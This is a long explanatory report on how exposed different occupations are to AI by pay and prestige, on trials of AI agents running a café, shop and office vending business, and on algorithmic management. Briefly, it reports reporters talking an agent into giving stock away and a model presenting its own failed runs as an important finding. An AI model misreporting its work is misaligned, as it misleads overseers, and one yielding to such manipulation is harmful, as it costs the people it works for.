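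Average exposure peaks just below the top of the pay scale. It rises from 0.182 in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations to 0.501 in the second-highest tenth, then drops to 0.446 in the highest. The reversal is sharper when occupations are sorted by exposure instead of pay. The median wage (in 2015 dollars) is about $38,600 for occupations that score below 0.1 and $75,300 for those between 0.4 and 0.5. Above 0.6 it falls to between $51,000 and $55,000, close to the $50,070 median for all occupations.

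As a group, the most exposed occupations earn middling pay because they include both well-paid and lower-paid jobs. Programmers (exposure score 0.941) and database administrators (0.944) earn a lot, while telephone operators (0.906), data entry keyers (0.833) and medical transcriptionists (0.867) do not. Among the best-paid occupations, medical jobs lower the average exposure, some much more than others. Radiologists, who read images and write reports, score 0.483, anesthesiologists score 0.250, and oral surgeons score 0.036, about the same as roofers.

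British data show a similar pattern. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked nine language models to rate 44 work activities, such as reading long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important 5,784 workers said each activity was in their own jobs. On a scale from 0 for the least exposed worker to 100 for the most exposed, the averages by skill group were:

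- 69 for higher managers, professionals and technicians;
- 65 for lower managers, associate professionals and clerical workers;
- 29 for skilled trades, personal services and sales;
- 14 for machine operatives, elementary occupations and customer service.

The two upper groups differ by only four points, and two of the nine models reversed their order. The gap between the upper half and the lower half is 37 points, and it was at least 31 in every model. Exposure in Britain therefore differs much more between office work and manual or service work than between senior and junior office jobs. All nine models ranked physical strength and stamina last among the 44 activities.

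Better-paid jobs also tend to be more comfortable. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared exposure with 21 O*NET items on working conditions in 754 occupations and found that more exposed jobs are less dull, dirty and dangerous. After controlling for physical demands, education, training, experience and wages, the link weakens on Felten's measure of exposure and can't be distinguished from zero on a measure of exposure to language models. So pleasant jobs are more exposed mostly because they tend to be desk jobs that require more education. This is consistent with research cited by Steele and Cruz, which found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it.

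These results support the cautious version of the inversion argument, that better-paid jobs are more exposed on average, but offer little evidence that exposure keeps rising up to the level of chief executive.

### Four groups of jobs

A correlation of 0.417 allows many exceptions. Steele and Cruz sorted 863 occupations into four groups, using the median salary (about $58,000 in 2022) and the median of their averaged exposure score as the dividing lines. The table uses their groups, but its numbers are Eloundou scores from Frank and colleagues. Those scores show roughly how exposed each example is and were not used to group the occupations.

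| | Lower exposure | Higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher pay** | Healthcare practice and skilled trades, e.g. dental hygienists (0.167), elevator repairers (0.175) | Computing, finance, law and much of management, e.g. software developers (0.868), financial managers (0.476) |
| **Lower pay** | Healthcare support and much manual and service work, e.g. nursing assistants (0.106), bartenders (0.200) | Office support and telephone sales, e.g. telemarketers (0.792), data entry keyers (0.833) |

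All four cells of the table contain many occupations, so anyone in the debate can find real jobs to support their side. Jobs would appear only in the top right and bottom left cells if pay alone decided exposure in the way the inversion argument suggests, and only in the other two if the usual assumption were right.

Dental hygienists are well paid for hands-on work in patients' mouths, and language models can help with the equivalent of three of the 18 tasks O*NET lists for them. Telemarketers are poorly paid and talk from a script, which leaves them little protection. Frey and Osborne's measure and Eloundou's both place them among the two most exposed occupations, although the measures are otherwise uncorrelated. Steele and Cruz consider workers with low pay and high exposure the most vulnerable. These workers often have less schooling than software developers, and they have smaller savings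 to live on while they retrain.

Steele and Cruz found the largest share of well-paid jobs with low exposure among occupations that typically require an associate degree or a trade qualification. Average exposure was highest among occupations that require a bachelor's degree. Chief executives are close to the line between the two higher-paid groups, so a slightly different choice of measures could move them into the other group.

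### What people use AI for

The scores so far describe what AI could do. Massenkoff and McCrory tried to measure how much of that potential people were using. As Steele and Cruz describe the method, they linked work-related conversations with Claude in August and November 2025 to about 18,000 O*NET tasks. A task scored 0 if it made up less than 0.0025 percent of the traffic, roughly 100 queries, or if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it below ½. Any other task scored

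0.5 + 0.5 × (share of its use that is automated)

If people let Claude do such a task by itself in 40 percent of cases and worked with Claude on the rest, the task would score 0.7. The average across occupations was only 0.08, and the highest score was 0.73. The Eloundou project estimated how much of each job a language model could fully automate, and the average was 0.32. The two scales differ, so the ratio of the averages is not an exact rate of uptake, but people were clearly using AI for much less than it could do. Steele and Cruz used a single week of data for their own measure, and about 85 percent of tasks had no Claude queries that week.

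Steele and Cruz found that workers often used ChatGPT to get and interpret information and to make decisions, all of which are a large part of senior work. People made very little use of either Claude or ChatGPT for directing staff, negotiating or building teams. This may reflect habit as much as the models' ability, since a manager who could get sound advice on a negotiation may never think to ask for it. Still, this split between analysis and dealing with people roughly matches the one in the objections to the inversion argument.

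Anthropic also classifies queries to Claude as augmentation or automation. A query counts as augmentation when someone asks Claude to check their work, explain something or develop a draft with them, and as automation when someone hands over the task with little or no further input. Steele and Cruz ranked 872 occupations by each kind of use and divided each ranking into tenths. Occupations in the second-highest tenth for augmentation paid about $7,000 a year more than those in the second-highest tenth for automation.

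This may mean that the best-paid work is harder to delegate, but the evidence is thin. The data include private use as well as work, so a parent who asks for help with a child's lesson counts towards the teaching occupations. The salaries date from 2022 and the queries from August 2025, before Claude became much better at coding on its own. About 40 percent of queries to the ordinary Claude app were automated, compared with 70 percent of those sent through the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own systems. Well-paid workers' tendency towards augmentation in 2025 could therefore weaken as their employers move from the chat app to software with Claude built in.

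Surveys of workers provide a check that does not depend on one company's records. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, with national figures ranging from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it. The link was stronger for workers who already had some standing: graduates, people whose work is abstract and people with a say in workplace decisions. At that stage workers were mostly choosing the tool themselves rather than having an employer choose it for them. Use has grown quickly since then. Henseke cites surveys in which the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026.

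### Prestige instead of pay

The inversion argument is about status as well as money, but no published study seems to have matched survey ratings of occupational prestige to AI exposure. The closest research is a working paper for the International Labour Organization, in which Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of occupations with those of people in a British survey. The comparison helps to show whether a language model can reproduce the public's ranking of jobs, but not which of those jobs it could do.

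One can get a rough idea by setting the American prestige ratings from 2012 beside the Eloundou scores:

| Occupation | Prestige (out of 9) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bartenders | 3.6 | 0.200 |
| Elevator repairers | 4.3 | 0.175 |
| Clergy | 6.3 | 0.333 |
| Chief executives (prestige of a large corporation's board member) | 6.9 | 0.452 |

Exposure rises with prestige in this table, apart from a small reversal at the bottom. In the two middle rows, elevator repairers earn about twice as much as clergy but have lower prestige and lower exposure, so prestige is a better guide to exposure than pay for this pair. Four occupations chosen because their pay and prestige do not match cannot establish a general rule. But prestige could plausibly track exposure more widely, because the public respects education and educated people tend to work with documents, such as sermons or contracts.

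Other evidence fits this explanation. Steele and Cruz also compared exposure with the complexity of each job's activities. The measures differed slightly more than they did for salary, and Felten's again rose most steeply. In Britain, Henseke, Davies and colleagues found that graduates ranked 25 percentile points higher in exposure than workers whose highest qualification was from secondary school. So exposure may well follow prestige more closely than pay. Clerical work would weaken that link, though, because it is among the most exposed work and isn't especially prestigious.

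### How far to trust the scores

Many of the ratings behind these measures come from language models. Henseke, Davies and colleagues compared nine models and found that they agree fairly well about which jobs are more exposed than others, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. But the models disagreed widely about how exposed the jobs are. One model scored fewer than 0.1 percent of British jobs above 0.5, while another scored 38 percent above that level. Headline figures for the share of jobs that are "highly exposed" therefore depend largely on which model rated them. The finding that work done by better-educated people is more exposed is much more reliable, because it depends on how the jobs rank.

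Agreement between models does not prove that they are right. One can think of each rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + bias shared by all models + one model's own bias + random error

Averaging nine models reduces the last two terms but not the bias the models share, which comparing them cannot reveal. They all learned from similar text, much of it containing claims that AI can write reports but cannot fix pipes. If those claims are exaggerated, every model's estimates will be skewed in the same direction, and exposure will appear to rise more steeply with pay than it really does. Measures based on AI usage avoid part of this problem, and Steele and Cruz's usage measure also rises with salary.

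Equal weighting of tasks is a smaller problem on average. According to Steele and Cruz, both Eloundou and colleagues and Massenkoff and McCrory found that weighting hardly changed their overall results, so it probably doesn't distort the general link with pay much. But it could distort a comparison between two particular occupations. Suppose that eight of a bartender's 20 tasks score ½, the rest score 0, and those eight take up only a tenth of the week. The published method gives 0.20, but weighting by time would give 0.05.

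The Eloundou scores also leave out robots, because they count only a language model and the software around it. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgül, Fregin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Webb's work has separate measures for AI, software and robotics. A bartender's Eloundou score of 0.200 is therefore evidence that language models cannot do much of the job. The inversion argument depends on the stronger claim that machines in general cannot do much of it, which the score does not support.

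The Eloundou ratings reflect what language models could do in mid-2023. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. Many of the tasks rated ½ needed software that did not yet exist, and developers have since built much of it. If every ½ became a 1, the chief executives' score could rise from 0.452 to at most 0.90 and the bartenders' from 0.200 to at most 0.40, which could double the gap between them.

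## Can AI do the work of top executives?

AI can already do much of a chief executive's analysis, and it makes good decisions in simulated companies until something unexpected happens. When researchers have let it run small real businesses, it has usually lost money. Chief executives also spend most of their week with other people, and there is little evidence so far that AI can persuade people or negotiate well.

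Ratings of the whole job are a poor guide, because they reversed within about a year. *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite* (Colvin, 2023) describes an OECD survey in which experts ranked top executives 47th out of 48 kinds of job for ease of automation, above only religious workers. The experts answered before ChatGPT came out, and a study published afterwards put chief executives among the 12 percent of occupations that software like it could change or eliminate most. Trials in which AI does executives' work are better evidence, but judging them requires knowing what that work is.

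### How chief executives spend their time

*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) reports how 27 heads of large companies, with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion, spent their time. The executives' assistants logged their time in 15-minute blocks for three months (Fortune, 2018). The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week. They had an average of 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 percent of their working time, or about 45 hours (Associations Now, 2018). Their contact with others was 61 percent face to face, 24 percent electronic, and 15 percent by phone or written correspondence (CEO Update).

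The exposure score for chief executives weights all their tasks equally. If the tasks that involve other people take the most time, as these diaries suggest, the score probably overstates the share of their working time that language models could take over.

The 27 executives are not typical of the occupation. All had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, as MGMA notes, and most people with the title run much smaller organisations. Porter and Nohria also began the study in 2006, long before video calls became routine, which matters because software can take part in a video call much more easily than in a factory visit.

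The diaries show how executives spent their time, but not for what purpose. An executive's work can be divided into six kinds: analysis, decision, communication, negotiation, persuasion and representation, which means appearing for the company before investors, officials and the public. A single meeting may include most of them. In a budget meeting, a chief executive may analyse the figures, bargain with two division heads, choose between their plans and then persuade the one whose plan was rejected to stay at the company. AI could do the analysis without shortening the meeting by much.

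### AI in charge of a café and a shop

In the most recent trials, an AI does the whole job of running a business. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona as its manager. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as placing orders, as well as write text. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini model and started with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Human baristas make and serve the food, and Mona sends them instructions through the messaging service Slack.

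Mona was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It was much worse at running the café day to day. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

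By mid-May, a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setting up. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. The café's main problem is that it has hardly any customers, and the model may still be cheaper than a human manager. If ten purchases bring in $80 in a day and the fees are about the same, a human manager in Stockholm would cost more.

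Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, which designed the shop, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna manages stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive.

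This shop is losing money too, though its staff seem content, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. A reporter for the news site SFGate found no customers there, according to a September 2026 summary on Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna has dismissed one employee, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had lost track of its own policy and needed a reminder before it acted.

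The losses are weak evidence about AI management, because there is no similar human-run business to compare either one with. New cafés and boutiques often lose money, and these two may be in bad locations. The eggs and the forgotten policy are better evidence, because they were clearly the agents' own mistakes. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes some of Mona's mistakes to its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an order drops out of the window, Mona has no record of it. A simple stock database would prevent many of these errors, so they are partly due to the set-up.

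### Project Vend and its AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the only one of these trials that put an AI boss above an AI worker, so we can ask what the boss contributed. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

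Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

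For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval. The shop spread to New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared.

Cash probably contributed little to the shop's profit. After its appointment as CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, as Anthropic had wanted. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. If an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $15, a 20 percent discount still leaves a profit of $2, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $10. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded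 that the shop may have made money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. A chief executive who knows only what the shop assistant knows, and makes the same mistakes, can be expected to add little. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions.

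Procedure helped most. Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was also more useful than the chief executive, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. These results fit the view that the shop gained from checklists and specialisation, which are ordinary tools of administration, and got little from leadership. In The Ideas Letter, Weatherby offers a more dramatic reading, treating Project Vend as a sign that software is absorbing the executive's function.

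Claudius was still easy to fool after the shop was improved. Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters told Claudius to be a communist and got it to give things away. According to Weatherby, it ordered a live fish and handed out a PlayStation as marketing. The models in all these experiments are older than the best ones available now, so the results are a lower bound on what AI can do in the job.

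### Simulated companies

Simulations can compare AI with people under the same conditions, which the shops cannot. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes one in which players ran a car company. According to the designers' own account, reprinted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), the game was a simplified model of the American car industry, using real data on sales and prices. Each round stood for a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to raise the company's market value for as long as possible without a virtual board firing them.

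Between February and July 2024, 344 people, including senior executives at a South Asian bank and students, played a business simulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played it too. It beat the best human players on nearly every measure and passed the top student's market share and profit three rounds ahead, but the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the top students. GPT-4o had pushed for growth and profit after its early successes, which left it badly placed when a shock like the Covid-19 pandemic cut demand. The top students had kept inventory low, avoided rigid contracts and grown more slowly.

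Some invented numbers show how a player can win on most measures and still lose the game. Suppose that a bold strategy earns 10 a year but carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal each year, while a cautious one earns 7 with a 5 percent chance. On average a player lasts 1/p years, where p is the yearly chance of dismissal, so that

expected total = yearly profit ÷ p

The bold player's expected total is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, and the cautious player's is 7 ÷ 0.05 = 140. But in most years before the shock, the bold player looks like the better executive.

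The bank executives, however, made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the virtual board also fired them sooner than the students. If the game is a fair test, the result counts against experienced executives as much as against the software. But the designers compared GPT-4o with only four of the 344 players, the two best students and two executives. The company behind the game was also the designers' own start-up, which works on similar simulations for businesses and governments. And the simulator supplied clean, complete data that few real firms have.

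Newer models have become much better at long chains of decisions in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that takes hours of planning. Within six months, the leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, the best model won 20 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players. Unlike game players, however, companies have to work out for themselves what the rules are and what counts as winning.

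### A board made of chatbots

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton tested AI on a task closer to real executive work. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, published in the Harvard Business Review, describes how human boards and a board of AI agents discussed the same business case. Six boards were made up of human executives and one of chatbots, according to the website of Britain's Institute of Directors. The agents followed the usual board meeting procedures and shared a structured memory. Evaluators then rated the boards on eight criteria.

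The AI board scored significantly higher than the human boards on decision quality, use of evidence, participation by members and planning how to carry out the decision. The human boards lost focus, kept returning to the same points and overlooked data. Experts who reviewed the sessions thought the AI board lacked empathy and did little to build trust among its members.

This is good evidence that AI can analyse a set of board papers and hold an orderly discussion of them. It is weaker evidence that AI can make good decisions, because the evaluators judged the discussion and nobody could see how the decision would turn out. A business case also comes with the relevant facts already selected. Trust matters less in an exercise because the members do not have to keep working together or ask a reluctant colleague to carry out the plan. Stadler and Reeves (2025) similarly note in *When AI Gets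 a Board Seat* that all the earlier studies they knew of took place under artificial conditions. At least one organisation has put AI on a real board. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director.

### Judgement in ordinary office work

An executive's judgement includes seeing which of many findings matter and noticing when a figure is wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested whether AI can do this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help.

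*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to plan workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Executives have to catch this kind of error regularly in departments' reports, for instance when sales appear to fall because a region has changed how it counts them.

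Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tasks are work that researchers and designers do, so they test judgement in general and not the judgement of chief executives. The October score of 65 percent also does not mean that Epoch could safely hand over 65 percent of the work, since it would still have to reject or correct each piece. But progress is quick. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

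The models are also getting better at learning from experience, which Claudius did badly. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou tested models on ten successive plays of a board game, and Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially. But a board game gives a clear result every time, while managers, as Leavitt observed, often never find out whether a decision was good.

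### Information that no report contains

Herzog's case for replacing top managers assumes that only aggregated data reaches them, but Porter and Nohria write that chief executives have to meet each group they deal with, partly to "gather the information needed to make good decisions". A conversation can reveal what a report leaves out, such as a finance director's doubts about a forecast or a project leader who keeps changing the subject.

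However, the same diaries partly support Herzog. BloombergQuint reports that the executives spent 55 percent of their meeting time with senior colleagues, 3 percent with customers and 1 percent with suppliers. In a week with 45 hours of meetings, that is about 80 minutes with customers and less than half an hour with suppliers. Much of what chief executives hear in person therefore comes through colleagues who have a reason to present it favorably.

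Her premise fits outside directors better than chief executives. Outside directors typically meet only a few times a year and see little of daily operations, according to INSEAD Knowledge, so board chairs often arrange site visits and talks with executives. These efforts suggest that board papers don't contain everything directors need to know.

Replacing executives with software could worsen the lack of first-hand knowledge. Mona knew the café through messages, orders and accounts, and bought eggs even though the kitchen had no stove, which anyone in the room could see. The baristas told it about the problem. In a company with thousands of employees and several layers of management, such a correction might take much longer to arrive, or might never be sent.

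One advantage of AI in gathering information is that it can talk to every employee at once. A chief executive who gave each of 10,000 employees 15 minutes would need 2,500 hours, or 40 working weeks of 62.5 hours. Software could hold all those conversations in a day. It might pick up things that no executive hears, provided employees told it the truth. They might be more frank with a machine than with the boss, or much less frank if they thought the boss could read a record of what they said.

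### Negotiation, persuasion and presence

Routine communication is the easiest of the people-related tasks for AI. Mona, Luna and Seymour Cash all directed others through written messages, and Luna's phone interviews show that agents can also hold a structured conversation. Negotiation is harder because the other side is looking for weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in to customers so readily because it was trained to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

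The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was no harder to persuade. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, it called the idea brilliant and began drafting terms. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Better instructions made both agents firmer over time, but Anthropic admits that its staff had also grown tired of pressing them for deals. A large company's suppliers, unions and takeover targets would keep pressing, because they have far more to gain from finding such a weakness.

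People also have to accept a decision before they will carry it out. David Wilkins of Harvard Law School told Colvin that leaders must persuade people "to be motivated to follow that decision", and doubted that a machine could make them feel heard. Luna's contented employees are slight evidence against this, but they took the job knowing who would manage them, and nobody has asked them to move to another city or accept a pay cut. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) found in a large experiment that people who led AI agents well also tended to lead groups of people well, so some of the skill seems to be the same in both cases. The experiment did not test whether people follow an AI leader as well as a human one.

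Software is least suited to representing the company. Porter and Nohria note that people treat an executive's face-to-face time as a signal of what or who is important. When a chief executive visits a worried customer, the customer can see that the company has given up hours that could have gone to someone else. An AI that can talk to every customer at the same time cannot send that signal, though it may solve the customer's problem faster.

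Many of the people who predict that AI will run companies have a stake in that prediction. Anthropic, which sells AI models, concluded from Project Vend that agents were close to being able to run a business by themselves. When the head of a technology company says that AI could do a chief executive's job, the remark advertises the company's product and puts the speaker at little risk, because no board is about to act on it. Executives in general seem more willing to apply the idea to others than to themselves. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94 percent thought that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members. The economist Anton Korinek told Colvin that machines would eventually be able to do everything chief executives do, but he left open how long that would take.

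Until AI can do the whole job, it may make executives more valuable instead of replacing them, as Colvin argues. A company also has only one chief executive, so saving part of that person's time doesn't remove a post. The executives Porter and Nohria studied spent 39 percent of their time on work that didn't involve meeting someone face to face. If AI saved ten analysts that share of their time, their employer could manage with about six. The same saving for a chief executive would free 24 hours a week, which most executives would probably fill with more meetings. Companies could more easily cut posts among the other senior officers, by merging two once the remaining work fits into one.

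## Are middle managers replaced before the workers they supervise?

A company may have hundreds of middle managers, so software that saves each of them some time can reduce the number it needs. In a few industries, software has replaced supervisors years before any machine could do the work they supervised. More often, it has taken over part of the manager's job, and each remaining manager supervises more people. Studies of firms that bought robots or invested in AI before 2020 found that managers became a smaller share of the workforce. The cuts to management layers in 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret, because the best-known companies that made them also had falling revenue or had hired too many people.

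Middle managers assign work, check on progress, report to the people above them, coach staff and settle disputes. Assigning, checking and reporting mostly involve passing on information, which is why Leavitt and Whisler predicted in 1958 that computers would reduce the number of middle managers. Software can do these tasks wherever the work leaves a digital record. Coaching and settling disputes have been harder to automate because they depend more on whether staff trust the person doing them.

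### Dispatchers before drivers

A traditional taxi firm had dispatchers who answered the phone and sent out cars by radio, and supervisors who checked on drivers. Uber and Lyft, which match passengers with drivers through a phone app, gave most of this work to software. When a passenger asks for a ride, the software picks a driver, sets the route and pays the driver after the trip. The passenger then rates the driver. By 2015 the software could apparently dismiss drivers whose ratings had slipped too far, according to the World Economic Forum's *Could machines replace middle management?*

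The same article called the removal of managers an interim step and predicted that Uber and Lyft would probably not keep any drivers once self-driving cars became common. Replacing drivers has taken much longer than replacing their managers. Uber carried its first passengers in 2010, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in the Phoenix area. People still drive most ride-hailing trips. This order fits Moravec's paradox, because software can choose a nearby car using little more than phone locations, while driving the car requires a machine to see and react.

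The taxi dispatching case supports the claim that managers are replaced before the people they manage, but it is weak evidence on whether status protects work, because dispatching was a modest office job. Dispatching was also easy to automate because taxi drivers work alone, which left their managers little teamwork to organise. Ride-hailing companies still employ people to deal with accidents and serious complaints. Automating the supervisors' work made booking easier, which attracted more passengers and created jobs for drivers, at least until driverless cars arrived.

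### Algorithmic management

Researchers call this kind of software algorithmic management because it fully or partly automates tasks that managers traditionally did. It has spread well beyond taxis. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) describes Amazon's warehouses, where robots bring goods to workers who pick and pack the items. A computer system tracks each worker's productivity in real time and recommends warnings and dismissals for those who miss their targets. Software has taken over much of the supervisor's monitoring in these warehouses, while people still pick and pack the items.

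The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey in which more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries said which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used. The tools instruct workers (e.g. by allocating shifts), monitor them (e.g. by tracking their speed or location) or evaluate them (e.g. by setting targets or rewarding good work).

| Share of firms using | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
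|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, but none of these tools coaches staff or settles disputes. Firms are also more cautious about using software to punish workers than to reward them. Across all six countries, 23 percent used it to reward good performance and 14 percent to sanction poor performance.

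The headline figures are high partly because the OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data. A system that logs working hours counts even if no algorithm analyses the log. Narrower questions produce lower figures. Desmarais (2025) reports a study for the European Commission that found a quarter of Europe's workplaces automated decisions that managers used to make. A European Parliament study, EPRS (2025), cites one survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3 percent of EU workers and another in which only 14.5 percent of firms used it. It adds that most of the tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

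The OECD survey can't show how many managers lost their jobs to these tools, since everyone who answered it was still a manager. Most of them liked the tools, and 60 percent thought their own decisions had improved. Their most common concern, reported by 28 percent of users, was that nobody knew who was accountable when the software made a wrong decision.

### Canadian firms that bought robots

To find out whether firms end up with fewer managers, researchers have to follow the same firms over time. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) did this for Canadian firms that bought robots. Canada makes few robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. In the version that Statistics Canada published, Dixon linked these records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to an official survey of 3,981 workplaces, which counted managers each year from 2001 to 2006.

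A 1 percent increase in a firm's robot capital went with about 0.08 percent fewer managers and 0.015 percent more employees overall. The effect is easier to see for a firm that doubles its stock of robots:

managers: 2^(−0.08) ≈ 0.95

all employees: 2^(0.015) ≈ 1.01

Such a firm would have about 5 percent fewer managers and 1 percent more staff. The difference between workplaces with and without robots was much larger. From 2001 to 2006, the number of managers fell 5 percent in workplaces that didn't adopt robots and 47 percent in those that did. Most of that drop came within two years.

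Dixon's explanation is that robots repeat a task without tiring or cutting corners, so a firm needs fewer people to check the work. An alternative is that these firms had already decided to cut managers and bought robots as part of that plan. In the survey, firms that invested in robots attached more importance to quality than other firms did, but not to reducing labour costs, which is some evidence against this alternative. The result for managers also hardly changed when Dixon compared robot buyers only with similar firms.

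The remaining managers lost authority as well. Employees took over decisions about training, and owners or head office took over the choice of production technology. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2021) uses a theoretical model to suggest why head office might take over decisions. In the model, a division's manager knows local conditions better than head office does but has different priorities. Automation makes the division more predictable, so head office can rely less on the manager's knowledge and make more decisions itself. Mid-level managers are left with day-to-day operations, even though the machines have replaced only tasks below them.

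The Canadian results do not show that managers were replaced before everyone they supervised, because robots also reduced the need for some skilled workers over the same period. The number of workers with vocational qualifications or associate degrees, such as machinists and technicians, fell about as much as the number of managers in the full sample, and less than half as much among closely matched firms. Employment grew among workers with a high school education or less and among university graduates. Firms hired more people to do the simple manual tasks that robots still could not do.

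### AI investment and flatter hierarchies

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question about AI in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. They used CVs to track who worked at listed American companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. They measured each company's investment in AI by the share of its employees who had AI skills. Nearly 70 percent of employees were junior, a group that included experienced specialists who managed nobody. About 20 percent were team leaders or middle managers, and 11 percent were department heads or executives.

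When a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, the junior share of its workforce rose by about 1.6 percentage points, while the middle and senior shares each fell by about 0.8 points. Because the senior share was much smaller to begin with, it fell by about 7 percent relative to its starting level, compared with 4 percent for the middle share. This fits the inversion argument better than the idea that technology shrinks only the middle of the hierarchy.

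But a smaller share of middle managers does not necessarily mean fewer of them. A company with 1,000 employees and 200 middle managers would have 192 after the change if it stayed the same size. If it grew by just over 4 percent, it would have 200 again. In earlier work, Babina and colleagues found that companies investing in AI grew. Their results therefore show that hierarchies became flatter, but not that anybody lost a job. Their data also end before language models could write reports or summarise meetings.

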